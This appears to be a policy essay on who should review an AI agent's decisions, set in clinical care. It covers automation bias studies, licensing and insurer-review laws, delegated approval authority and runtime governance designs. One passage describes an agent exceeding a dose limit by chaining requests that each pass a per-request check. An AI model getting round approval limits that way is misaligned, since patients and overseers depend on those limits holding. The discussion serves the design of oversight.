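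Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested 140 radiologists on chest X-rays. Neither years of experience nor a speciality in chest imaging predicted how much AI assistance helped or harmed a radiologist's accuracy. Even their accuracy without AI was a poor predictor. The study measured changes in accuracy with AI, not the share of AI errors that a person catches, so it does not refute premise 2. It does make credentials a weak basis for predicting how well someone will review an AI's work.

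The evidence therefore supports a modest version of premise 2. People who are better at a task usually catch more AI errors in it, but the size of their advantage varies widely between experiments. Most of the studies compare levels of experience within one field, so they are weaker evidence on whether a specialist from a different field would do worse.

### Biased experts and well-briefed generalists

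Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Experts have it too, which suggests that competence is not enough to catch errors and so challenges premise 2. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestions were correct, 37 percentage points more than when the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

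These figures probably don't apply directly to everyday practice. As Sánchez notes, the system in the mammography experiment was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The eye-tracking study also deliberately used a set of cases in which errors were more common than usual. Rarer errors could reduce the problem, or worsen it by giving reviewers less reason to stay alert.

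Automation bias also affects people whose job is to check. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found that pharmacists doing a simulated medication check were less accurate when an AI system gave them bad advice without indicating how uncertain it was. Training does not remove the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately flawed AI suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

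*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested experts outside medicine. Twelve people with teaching experience rated educational videos, then saw an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had secretly changed. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong. Their ratings of how much they agreed with the scores separated altered scores from sound ones with an accuracy of 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers left out any error that someone could not verify from the video alone, so the result is little evidence about errors that only a specialist would recognise.

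In the invented example, automation bias could cancel the benefit of matching. If it halved the matched reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 40%, errors after review would rise from 27 to 43, slightly more than the 40 with no review. Competence makes good review possible, but the clinic still has to check that its experts are catching errors.

How the agent presents the question could affect the expert's answer. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking colleagues for advice. A doctor who sees a proposed diagnosis first may look for evidence that confirms it. An agent that sends a finished proposal for approval puts its reviewer in the same position. For the blood thinner, the clinic could instead show the doctor the test result and history and ask what dose they would choose before showing them the agent's proposal.

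A different objection to premise 2 is that a reviewer may not need specialist knowledge if AI can supply it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each patient with help from the language model AMIE, and another did so without it. Three subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which were assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones. Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unassisted assessments and 17.8% of the assisted ones.

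This is good evidence that AI can help generalists do specialist work. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, likewise cites several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI. These results don't show that generalists can catch the AI's mistakes. The trial had no group of subspecialists doing the same assessments, and the researchers relied on subspecialists to identify the errors. The benefit reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* depends on the advice being correct. Residents found 69% of real aneurysms without the aneurysm software and all of them with it, but its false alarms misled them more than any other readers.

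Catching some errors depends more on having the right information than on specialist knowledge. In the cardiology trial, AMIE saw two measurements of a patient's heart function that disagreed and concluded that one was a mistake. Both were accurate. They differed because the patient had been treated between the two tests, but AMIE did not have the dates. A general cardiologist found the explanation in the patient's records. For errors like this, a generalist who knows the patient may be a better match than a specialist who does not.

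A generalist can also reduce the specialist's workload without having the final say. Suppose a generalist raises concerns about 60% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the correct ones, at e = 4%. The matched specialist then settles 120 of every 1,000 decisions. If the specialist is as accurate on those as on other cases, about 23 errors remain, compared with 27 when the specialist reviews all 1,000, because the specialist has fewer chances to overturn correct proposals. In practice, the 120 cases may be harder than average, which would shrink or remove the advantage.

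### The harm of a mismatched review

Even a reviewer who never overturns a correct decision can do harm by making others believe that someone competent has checked the work. In the example, the mismatched reviewer approves 896 proposals, of which 32 (3.6%) are wrong, hardly better than the 4% before review. The matched reviewer approves about 949, of which eight (0.8%) are wrong. If the clinic's records show only "approved by a doctor", nobody can tell whether that doctor had the right expertise. A nurse or pharmacist may then let through a dose they would have questioned if no doctor had approved it.

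Reviewers can also misjudge their own accuracy. In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, AI support made doctors more confident, and withdrawing it reduced their confidence but not their accuracy. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* likewise reports that clinicians' confidence was unrelated to whether the AI was right, even though their diagnoses were correct 62.5% of the time when it suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it did not.

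Agents make this problem worse, because the reviewer may see only the end of a long process. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, warns that an agent's output can depend on hundreds of intermediate steps that the user never sees, and calls for safeguards beyond a "checkbox nod to a human-in-the-loop". A specialist who can see only a proposed dose may not notice that the agent took the patient's weight from an old record.

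People who approve an action also tend to become responsible for it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about AI that carries out tasks for them. One of the study's main themes was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". If the dermatologist at the clinic approves a higher dose of the blood thinner, they may have to answer for a decision they were not equipped to judge.

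Fear of blame can change a reviewer's decision. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that legal worries would push them to follow up an aneurysm flagged by AI even if they doubted it was there. According to Sánchez, doctors could face claims either for following bad AI advice or for rejecting good advice. A reviewer who doesn't know enough to defend disagreeing with the agent has more reason to go along with it, or to order another test just in case.

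A mismatched review can also waste time, as when a hospital page goes to a doctor who isn't responsible for the patient. The dermatologist might spend twenty minutes reading the file before passing it to someone else. But insisting on a specialist can also cause delays that deny patients timely care. This objection is serious where specialists are scarce. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that 27 US states have no centre of excellence for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death.

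In the invented example, when e = 4%, using the matched reviewer leads to about 13 fewer errors per 1,000 decisions than letting the agent act alone. If waiting for that reviewer would seriously harm more than 13 of the 1,000 patients, and each prevented error is about as serious as that harm, the clinic should not wait. But the matched reviewer also leads to about 101 fewer errors than the mismatched one. A shortage of specialists may therefore justify letting a capable generalist or a well-tested agent decide sooner, but it is a poor reason to give the decision to whoever is free.

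### Which versions of the conclusion survive

The strictest version of the argument, that a specialist must review every consequential decision, fails when the agent makes fewer errors than the specialist would introduce, or when waiting for a review does more harm than the review prevents.

A rule that matches decisions to specialities by job title or certificate is easier to follow, but the evidence for it is weak. Speciality did not predict the effect of AI assistance in Yu's study, and experts caught no more AI errors than non-experts in Roser's. A clinic with no better evidence can still use credentials to narrow the list of candidates, provided it then checks how those candidates perform.

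The argument holds only if a system counts on a reviewer to make its decisions safer. In that case, its operator needs evidence that the reviewer removes more harm than they add on this kind of decision, which requires estimates of c, w and e. A clinic could get these estimates by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewer's work. The cases would need to include both correct and incorrect proposals from the agent, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score if every proposal were wrong.

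A more limited version of the argument, which needs less evidence, is that an operator should not count approval from someone without relevant competence as a safeguard. If nobody suitable is available, the system can wait, take a reversible step, or act under a rule that someone competent approved in advance. Each option has its own risks, but none relies on approval from someone who lacks the competence to judge the action.

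"Relevant competence" can mean skill in oversight as well as a medical speciality. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are typically either experts in the subject or oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert who knows nothing about blood thinners might notice that an agent had opened the wrong patient's file, but would be a poor judge of whether a low test result calls for a higher dose. The operator therefore has to match reviewers to the errors it expects, and some decisions may need two people.

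A well-matched expert can also lose skill. In a study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI before their centres introduced an AI detection system. In the three months afterwards, their rate without AI fell to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may never build the same skills. If so, operators will have to keep measuring their reviewers' skills, and perhaps give them regular practice without AI.

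Expertise is also useless if the reviewer cannot act on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access is an adequate understanding of the situation. The local haematologist in the clinic example could have epistemic access without causal power.

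## Licences and the law on who may decide

For many decisions, the law limits whom a clinic or its software can choose as a reviewer, mainly by requiring a licence. A haematologist who knows exactly which dose a patient needs may still have no right to order it if the patient is in another state.

### What a licence fixes

A licence names a profession and a place, permits certain acts, and counts only while its holder is in good standing.

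Medical licensing rules prevent the agent and the clinic manager from deciding on the dose. In California, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a natural person with a licence in good standing may practise medicine, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients. Doctors may use AI as a tool, but they need not always see or speak to a patient before deciding on treatment. A doctor could therefore change the dose after reading a message from the agent, provided the patient had already had an appropriate examination and the care was as good as other careful doctors would give in similar circumstances.

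The patient's location rules out the haematologist in another state. In US telehealth, a doctor usually needs a licence from the state the patient is in at the time, wherever the doctor is. If the patient had sent in the test result while visiting relatives in a third state, even the patient's own doctor might lack the right licence, although some states make exceptions for existing patients who are travelling. An agent that checks licences against the home address on file could get this wrong. Most states belong to a compact that speeds up applications from doctors licensed elsewhere, but the doctor still needs a licence from each state.

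The scope of practice is the set of acts that a licence permits. A US medical licence is usually general, so it does not confine doctors to the speciality they trained in. A dermatologist's licence covers adjusting a blood thinner, as a haematologist's does. Nurses and pharmacists have narrower scopes, which vary more between states.

A board can suspend or restrict a licence overnight, for example by barring a doctor from prescribing certain drugs. A directory that recorded the licence last year may be out of date, so the system needs to check the licence's current status when the decision comes up.

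California has written some of this into a law on AI in clinics, AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Like most California laws signed this year, it should take effect in January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars clinics from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licence-holders, or to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. If the invented clinic were in California, the agent could not raise the dose alone, and prompting the clinic manager to click "approve" would probably not help.

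The final version of AB 1979 requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider keeps the ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. An April version, described in the California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), would have required the professional to exercise that judgement when approving a decision based on AI output. A doctor who was free to question an AI-recommended dose but approved it without looking would have broken the April version more clearly than the final one.

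### Licences and expertise

A licence does not guarantee expertise. A dermatologist can be licensed to prescribe a drug whose dose they have not adjusted for years, and a medical board normally acts against a doctor only after something has gone wrong.

Someone can also be an expert without a licence. A haematologist who retired last month and let their licence lapse knows as much about the drug as they did before. An agent could still ask them for advice, as long as someone with a licence makes the decision.

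Allowing only licence-holders to decide can add errors when an AI system is more accurate than the available doctors. The best defence of the rule is accountability, since a licensing board can investigate a doctor, restrict their practice or end their career, but has no comparable power over an AI agent. That is a reason to have a responsible person, but it does not show that this person will improve the decision. States can also relax the requirement, as Utah has by waiving enforcement of its licensing rules for certain AI services.

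### California's test for insurers' reviewers

Some laws require expertise as well as a licence, and the clearest examples concern health insurers. Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether requested care is medically necessary. It is called prior authorization when it happens before the patient receives the care. Insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment, but it can delay or block care that a patient needs. *SB 1120* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) cites a class action alleging that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off rehabilitative care for elderly patients.

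The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), usually called SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. Under the law, AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only licensed physicians or other licensed health professionals "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may determine medical necessity. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case.

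Suppose a doctor wants to switch a patient to a newer blood thinner, and the insurer has to approve the switch first. The insurer's agent can compare the request with the insurer's guidelines, as long as it uses this patient's records and not only data about groups of patients. If the agent concludes that the switch is unnecessary, it cannot refuse the request. It has to find a licensed person who is competent to judge the choice between these two drugs.

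The competence test is older than the AI provisions. The committee's analysis lists it under existing law, and SB 1120 kept it in subdivision (e), which allows only someone who meets the test to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. The bill added a subdivision on software that refers back to this rule. Three insurance industry groups opposed the bill unless the legislature removed the requirement for a licensed professional to give final approval to decisions involving AI. However, California already required a qualified person to make denials, so the main change was to state that software could not take that person's place.

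The phrase "a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional who is competent" is grammatically ambiguous. It could mean that both must be competent, or that any licensed physician qualifies and only the other professionals have to show competence. On the second reading, the insurer could send the blood thinner request to a dermatologist. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a physician who knows nothing about the treatment would not protect the patient.

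Even on the first reading, SB 1120 does not define competence or specify what evidence would establish it. "Specific clinical issues" suggests a narrow category, closer to choosing between particular blood thinners than to cardiology as a whole. An insurer could rely on a job title, a certificate or a record of past decisions, which differ in how well they indicate competence, as the section on expertise showed. The law also sets no minimum review time. It requires the insurer's medical director to hold a California licence, but does not specify in the same section which state must license the other reviewers.

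The software provisions are also unclear in places. The law firm Proskauer points out in *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* (2024) that the law defines artificial intelligence but not "algorithm" or "other software tool". Nor is it clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying, which suggests that approving is allowed, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional. The more permissive reading is probably right, because the older rule allows an insurer's ordinary staff to approve requests.

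"Delay" is harder for an agent that consults people. If the agent doubts that the new drug is necessary and queues the request for a specialist, the patient waits because of the software's judgement. SB 1120 allows extra time for an expert. The normal limit is five business days, or 72 hours when waiting would seriously threaten the patient's health. If the insurer needs an expert reviewer and will miss the deadline, it must tell the doctor and patient in writing, specify the expert it will consult and give an expected date. An agent could prepare that notice, but a cautious insurer would have a person decide whether the case needs an expert.

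The law also requires a denial to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it, so the treating doctor can challenge a reviewer whose specialty doesn't fit the case. For example, a haematologist can ask a dermatologist who denied a request how they came to review it.

### Arizona, Medicare and Illinois

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An older rule, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, already required a medical director with an active, unrestricted Arizona licence to sign denials of prior authorization.

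The enacted text never mentions AI, although an earlier Arizona House version would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) still says the final law stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair account of its effect, since a recommendation from software is a recommendation from another source. The broader wording also covers a director who signs whatever a junior colleague suggests. But the law does not require the director's specialty to match the case, so a medical director who trained as a paediatrician could review the blood thinner request and meet every condition in the text.

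Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has rules closer to California's. Private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage. Before they refuse care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional must review the decision. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) that the reviewer needs expertise in the field of medicine or health care appropriate to the service, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers may use algorithms to assist, for example to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but they cannot end the care on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient.

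According to FindLaw's *Organization determinations* (2025), the reviewer's licence can come from any US state or territory, as long as it is current, unrestricted and covers the review. If the same rule applied to a Medicare Advantage insurer's refusal to pay for the new drug, the out-of-state haematologist who cannot change this patient's dose could review that refusal. Reviewing payment for a treatment is a different decision from approving the treatment, even when the medical question is the same.

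Doctors' groups wanted reviewers' expertise to match the treating doctor's more closely, but The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that CMS, which runs Medicare, had refused to require reviewers from the same speciality. CMS expected insurers to use a reviewer from that speciality in some cases, and in others someone with specialised training, certification or clinical experience in the field. This compromise seems sensible because job titles are only weakly linked to catching errors, but it also leaves insurers to judge their own reviewers, at least until an audit. CMS planned audits in 2024 that would check reviewers' expertise, among other things, at insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members.

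Medicare also uses peers in separate reviews of the quality of care. *Involvement of health care practitioners other than physicians*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), requires organisations that review care from practitioners who are not physicians to consult those practitioners' peers. A related eCFR rule reserves decisions about diagnoses and procedures for physicians and sends technical questions about billing codes to people trained in coding, so a single case can need two reviewers.

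The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, restricts the use of AI in therapy and psychotherapy. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. It may generate treatment plans only if the licensed professional reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

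Under the Act, a person's authority to approve depends only on their licence. The list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and music therapists, and ends with any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Read literally, this excludes psychiatrists, who are physicians, though lawmakers may have wanted to leave physicians to their own licensing law. A listed therapist can approve an AI system's treatment plan for a client with a severe eating disorder under the Act, even if they have never treated one. Other professional rules may discourage the therapist from taking the case, but an agent that checks only for a listed licence will not apply them.

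| Law | Decision it covers | Licence required | Expertise required | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Physician or other health professional | Competence in the specific clinical issues, possibly only for non-physicians | May not deny, delay or modify |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Denying claims or prior authorization as medically unnecessary | Medical director, with an Arizona licence for prior authorization | None stated | No mention of AI; the director may not rely solely on any other source |
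| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusing care, fully or partly, as medically unnecessary | Current, unrestricted licence from any US state or territory | Expertise in the appropriate field and knowledge of coverage rules | May assist |
| Illinois therapy law | Approving therapy plans that AI has drafted | Illinois therapy licence from a set list | None stated | May draft plans for review; may not decide or conduct therapy |

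### When an agent asks instead of a doctor

Doctors often consult colleagues elsewhere, and state licensing laws allow this. Section 2060 of California's Business and Professions Code exempts a practitioner from outside the state who is in "actual consultation" with a practitioner licensed in California. The outside doctor must hold a licence where they live, and may not give orders or have ultimate authority over the care of a patient in California. Other states have their own versions of this exception, and some limit how often a doctor can use it.

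Whether this exception covers a request from an agent depends on who is asking. If the patient's own doctor tells the agent to get an opinion from the out-of-state haematologist, then reads the reply and chooses the dose, the agent is only carrying messages between two doctors. The exception should apply much as it would if an assistant had made the call. If the agent asks on its own initiative and then changes the dose, no local practitioner is involved in the consultation, and the reason for the exception, that a locally licensed doctor stays responsible for the patient, no longer holds.

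A standing instruction falls between these cases. For example, the patient's doctor might set the agent to consult the haematologist whenever a result is low and to have the opinion ready by morning. There is a good argument that the doctor is still the one consulting, since nothing happens to the patient until the doctor has read the opinion. But section 2060 does not mention software, and a licensing board could take a stricter view of a service that sends hundreds of these requests. In the safest design, the request names the local doctor, the reply is addressed to that doctor, and the agent cannot act on the reply.

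Informal advice raises a separate problem of liability. In a "curbside" consultation, a doctor asks a colleague a quick question, often without naming the patient or sharing the record. US courts have usually found that the colleague does not become the patient's doctor and so owes the patient no duty of care. The Minnesota Supreme Court limited that protection in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about a patient she thought should be admitted. By her account, he told her the patient did not need to be in hospital. The patient died three days later. The court held that the doctor could owe the patient a duty, even without a doctor-patient relationship, because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision.

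The hospital doctor controlled access to a bed, and the court distinguished this from giving a casual opinion to a colleague. An agent's request may resemble the Minnesota call more than a chat in a corridor, because the agent identifies the patient, attaches the record, asks for an answer to act on and stores the reply. If a haematologist answers such requests every evening, the law may not treat them as informal.

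### What a nurse or pharmacist may settle

A pharmacist might have solved the problem, but the five people at the clinic did not include one. Many US states let pharmacists adjust certain drugs under a written agreement with a physician, and many clinics manage blood thinners this way. A hypothetical agreement might let the pharmacist raise the weekly dose by up to 10% when a result is slightly low, the patient has missed no doses and no other medicine has changed. Within those limits, the pharmacist could settle the request this evening. If the result were far below the range, or the patient mentioned bleeding, the pharmacist would have to call a physician.

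Nurses' powers depend on their type of licence, so "nurse" is too broad a label for an agent's directory. A registered nurse can usually carry out a physician's order or follow an approved protocol, but cannot prescribe a new dose. Nurse practitioners, who have further training, can prescribe without a physician's supervision in roughly half of US states and need some form of agreement or supervision in the others.

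*Generative AI Needs a Pilot* (Miura, Takahashi and Kubota, 2026) proposes that advanced practice nurses, a group that includes nurse practitioners, be the first to check much of what AI produces in primary care. Checking fluent AI text takes time, a burden the paper calls a "verification tax", and the work tends to fall on physicians if nobody assigns it. Under the proposal, nurses would review messages to patients and draft notes, and physicians would sign off the notes. Nurses could also handle low-risk triage (sorting patients by urgency) within a set protocol.

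Miura and colleagues propose that physicians be responsible for decisions about diagnosis, and that a physician or pharmacist review suggestions about medicines. Only physicians could authorise orders, prescriptions and referrals. They chose these limits to suit many countries, so the limits are stricter than the law where nurse practitioners already prescribe. A US clinic that adopted them unchanged would send physicians some decisions that a nurse practitioner could lawfully make.

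The plan matches work to training better than a single queue for physicians would. Its weak point is how it sorts messages. Suppose the agent drafts a reply telling the patient not to worry about the low result and to keep taking the same dose. The reply looks routine, so it would go to a nurse, but it contains a decision about medication. Miura and colleagues would have nurses escalate any message that implies a new diagnosis or treatment, which addresses part of the problem, but a decision to change nothing is easier to miss. The proposal is a commentary without trial results, so it is not yet known how often first reviewers would approve a message that a physician should have seen.

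### Who may see the patient's record

Privacy law limits who can see the information a reviewer needs. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, counts consultation between health care providers about a patient as treatment, and it generally lets a clinic share records for treatment without asking the patient for separate permission. The out-of-state haematologist may therefore be allowed to read the record of a patient they are not allowed to treat. An agent has to check separately that a reviewer is licensed to make the decision and permitted to see the record.

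HIPAA usually limits disclosures to the minimum necessary, but it exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment. A company that handles records for a clinic, such as the agent's supplier, needs a contract requiring it to protect them. According to the Medical Board of California, the state's medical privacy act generally forbids using medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care, unless the patient or the law allows it. AB 1979 extends that act to businesses that offer health care chatbots. SB 1120 keeps an older rule that insurers may request only the information reasonably necessary for their decision.

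HIPAA gives extra protection to a therapist's private session notes, and separate federal rules cover addiction treatment records. Illinois's mental health law also makes therapy records confidential. If the patient on the blood thinner also sees a therapist, the agent should not attach the therapy notes just because they are in the same file.

These limits affect how an agent looks for a reviewer. If it sent the full record to five people and only one was needed, it would expose the record to four people unnecessarily. The agent could first send a short description without the patient's name, such as "low result on a long-term blood thinner, reply needed tonight", and release the record only to the person who accepts. This adds a step, and a vague description may lead the wrong person to accept. For a rare disease, even a few details may identify the patient.

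HIPAA lets providers use patients' records to evaluate professionals' competence, but it counts this as part of running the organisation, not as treatment, so the minimum-necessary limit applies. A clinic that builds test cases from past decisions should therefore remove any patient information the test does not need.

### Engineers' seals and registered principals

Engineering also has rules on both licences and competence. US states license professional engineers, who put a seal on plans to show that they take responsibility for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence. A civil engineer who designs roads may hold the same state licence as one who designs bridges, but should not seal a bridge plan without the relevant knowledge.

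Unlike the medical laws above, the code bars engineers from signing plans prepared outside their direction and control. An engineer who receives a finished bridge design from an AI agent, checks it for an hour and seals it may break this rule even if the design is sound. An agent working for an engineer would therefore have to involve the engineer from the start, when the engineer can still set the assumptions. A doctor approving a proposed dose may see only the last step, which is one of the weaknesses Kantor identified in the review of agents' work.

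In finance, the licence depends partly on the employer. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal" to approve most advertising to ordinary investors before a firm uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed an exam for a particular kind of business and whom the firm has registered with FINRA. Advertising for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price, generally needs a principal with a specific options qualification. An AI agent that drafts an options advertisement must therefore find a suitably qualified principal registered with the firm that will use it. A principal who leaves for a competitor can no longer approve the old firm's advertisements, even if they know its products well.

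## Authority to approve

Approval authority is the right to approve a particular action on behalf of whoever granted that right. An options principal who changes firms loses this authority but keeps their knowledge of options. The authority has to come from someone entitled to grant it, not from study or exams. A clinic, for example, grants it when it puts a doctor in charge of a patient's prescriptions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which act for a person under a "mandate", a record that the person creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke.

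### Authority, expertise, licences and accountability

An expert's "yes" is evidence that an action is right, while an approver's "yes" permits the action even if it is a mistake. The patient's own doctor can therefore authorise a dose of the blood thinner that is too high. If the agent applies the ideal dose on the local haematologist's recommendation alone, it is still acting without authorisation. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), which covers AI agents that make things such as images and interfaces, also treats correctness and authority as separate questions. It adds that confidence cannot substitute for authority, because a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make.

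Some approvals need no expertise. A competent adult can usually refuse a blood thinner against medical advice, because the choice belongs to the patient. An agent that always picked the best dose would still need the patient's consent. High accuracy can therefore justify dropping a review only if the review exists to catch errors. Similarly, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene at it.

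A licence covers a class of acts, while authority comes from the organisation or person whose decision it is and may cover only one patient or account. The law restricts who can receive authority, so a clinic cannot authorise its manager to prescribe, but it can be as selective as it likes among the people the law allows. California's SB 1120, for example, determines who is qualified to refuse care as unnecessary, but the insurer chooses which qualified people do so on its behalf.

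Accountability means having to answer for the result. The person with authority over a decision is normally accountable for it, but not always. A physician who lets a pharmacist adjust doses may still have to answer for setting unsafe limits, even though the pharmacist made each decision. An organisation can also blame a reviewer who had no power to stop the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states that organisations should assign responsibility only where control exists. By that principle, the clinic should not hold the dermatologist responsible for a dose that the dermatologist could comment on but not block.

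### The usual limits

Approval authority usually has five limits. The table shows them for the pharmacist from the earlier example, who adjusts doses under an agreement with a physician, and for someone who buys equipment for a company. Both sets of limits are invented.

| Limit | Pharmacist | Company buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Adjusting one class of blood thinner | Buying office equipment |
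| Amount | Up to 10% of the weekly dose | Up to $5,000 per order |
| Patient or system | Patients the physician has enrolled | One department's account |
| Time | Until the agreement expires | Until the end of the financial year |
| Passing it on | Not permitted | To one named deputy |

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) formalizes several of these limits for AI agents. A delegation can depend on a condition, such as the region in which the agent acts, or expire at a set time. It can also have a maximum depth, which limits how many times the authority can be passed on. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that use people's online accounts, adds that the account holder must be able to withdraw the authority and cannot give an agent more rights than the account has.

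An agent can easily evade a limit on amount by accident. If it asks the pharmacist for a 10% increase three times, and each request is within the limit, the dose ends up about 33% higher (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). Software that checks each request separately would pass all three. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of existing authorisation software, which is designed to decide each request without regard to earlier ones. A limit on amount therefore needs a period, such as 10% a month, and the software needs a record of what people have already approved.

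A fixed expiry date is simple to enforce, but circumstances can change before it arrives. When Pan asked an executive at a global bank about updating an agent's mandate as soon as circumstances change, the executive had no ready answer and said the problem needed more study. In the clinic, the safer choice is to list events that end the authority early, such as a report of bleeding.

Any list of limits on an agent's authority still needs interpretation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law, the law on people who act for others. Under that law, an agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and the agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. If a doctor approves a higher dose, booking the follow-up blood test is probably incidental to it, but stopping another medicine is not. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the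 danger in software with a person who tells an agent to "fix grades and notify everyone" and gives it full access to the live system, so a vague instruction becomes broad authority. The slides recommend that the agent prepare the exact changes and a person release them.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) represents the limits as a set of permitted actions, which it calls a delegation envelope. An action a is inside the envelope only if it passes four tests together:

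σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)

The tests concern meaning (σ), evidence (ε), procedure (π) and the institution (ι). For the blood thinner, the tests might be whether a higher dose fits the doctor's instructions, whether the test result is recent, whether someone has checked the patient's other medicines, and whether the clinic lets the agent make this change. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it.

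Software often has to infer from ordinary language whether an action passes the four tests, so a second version of the envelope uses probabilities. The agent may act if the probability that the action passes all four reaches a threshold, which can be higher for more severe actions. Confidence still cannot substitute for authority, so an agent's confidence that a dose is right is irrelevant to whether it may change the dose. But relying on confidence about what an instruction covers is harder to avoid, because human assistants also have to interpret their instructions.

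Under the probabilistic version with a 95% threshold, even a perfectly calibrated agent could take up to 50 actions outside the envelope in every 1,000. An estimate is also unnecessary for questions such as whether the clinic has authorised dose changes, since the clinic can record the answer and the agent can look it up.

### Decisions that need two people

The clinic can ask the local haematologist for advice on the dose and the clinic manager for approval of spending. The haematologist cannot approve the dose and the manager cannot judge a drug, but this is not a problem if the clinic does not ask them to.

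Suppose the patient's own doctor wants to switch the patient to a newer blood thinner that the clinic would pay for, and the price is high enough to need the manager's approval. The doctor can judge the drug and authorise the prescription but not the expense, and the manager can authorise only the expense, so the switch needs approval from both.

*Overlaying Governance* includes a form of joint approval in which an action goes ahead only if a set number of people agree, such as two out of five. The clinic's rule has to require approval from both a doctor and a manager, because two managers could satisfy a two-out-of-five rule without anybody having judged the drug. The agent should also ask the doctor and the manager different questions. If both get the same general request to approve the switch, each may assume that the other has checked the cost.

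### Holding a decision until someone answers

Tallam proposes a design for controlling what agents do inside companies. One part, the reasoning plane, decides whether an action may go ahead. Four other parts enforce the decision through the company's network, identity systems, devices and data. The design has six ways to interrupt an agent: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Most authorisation software can only allow or deny a request.

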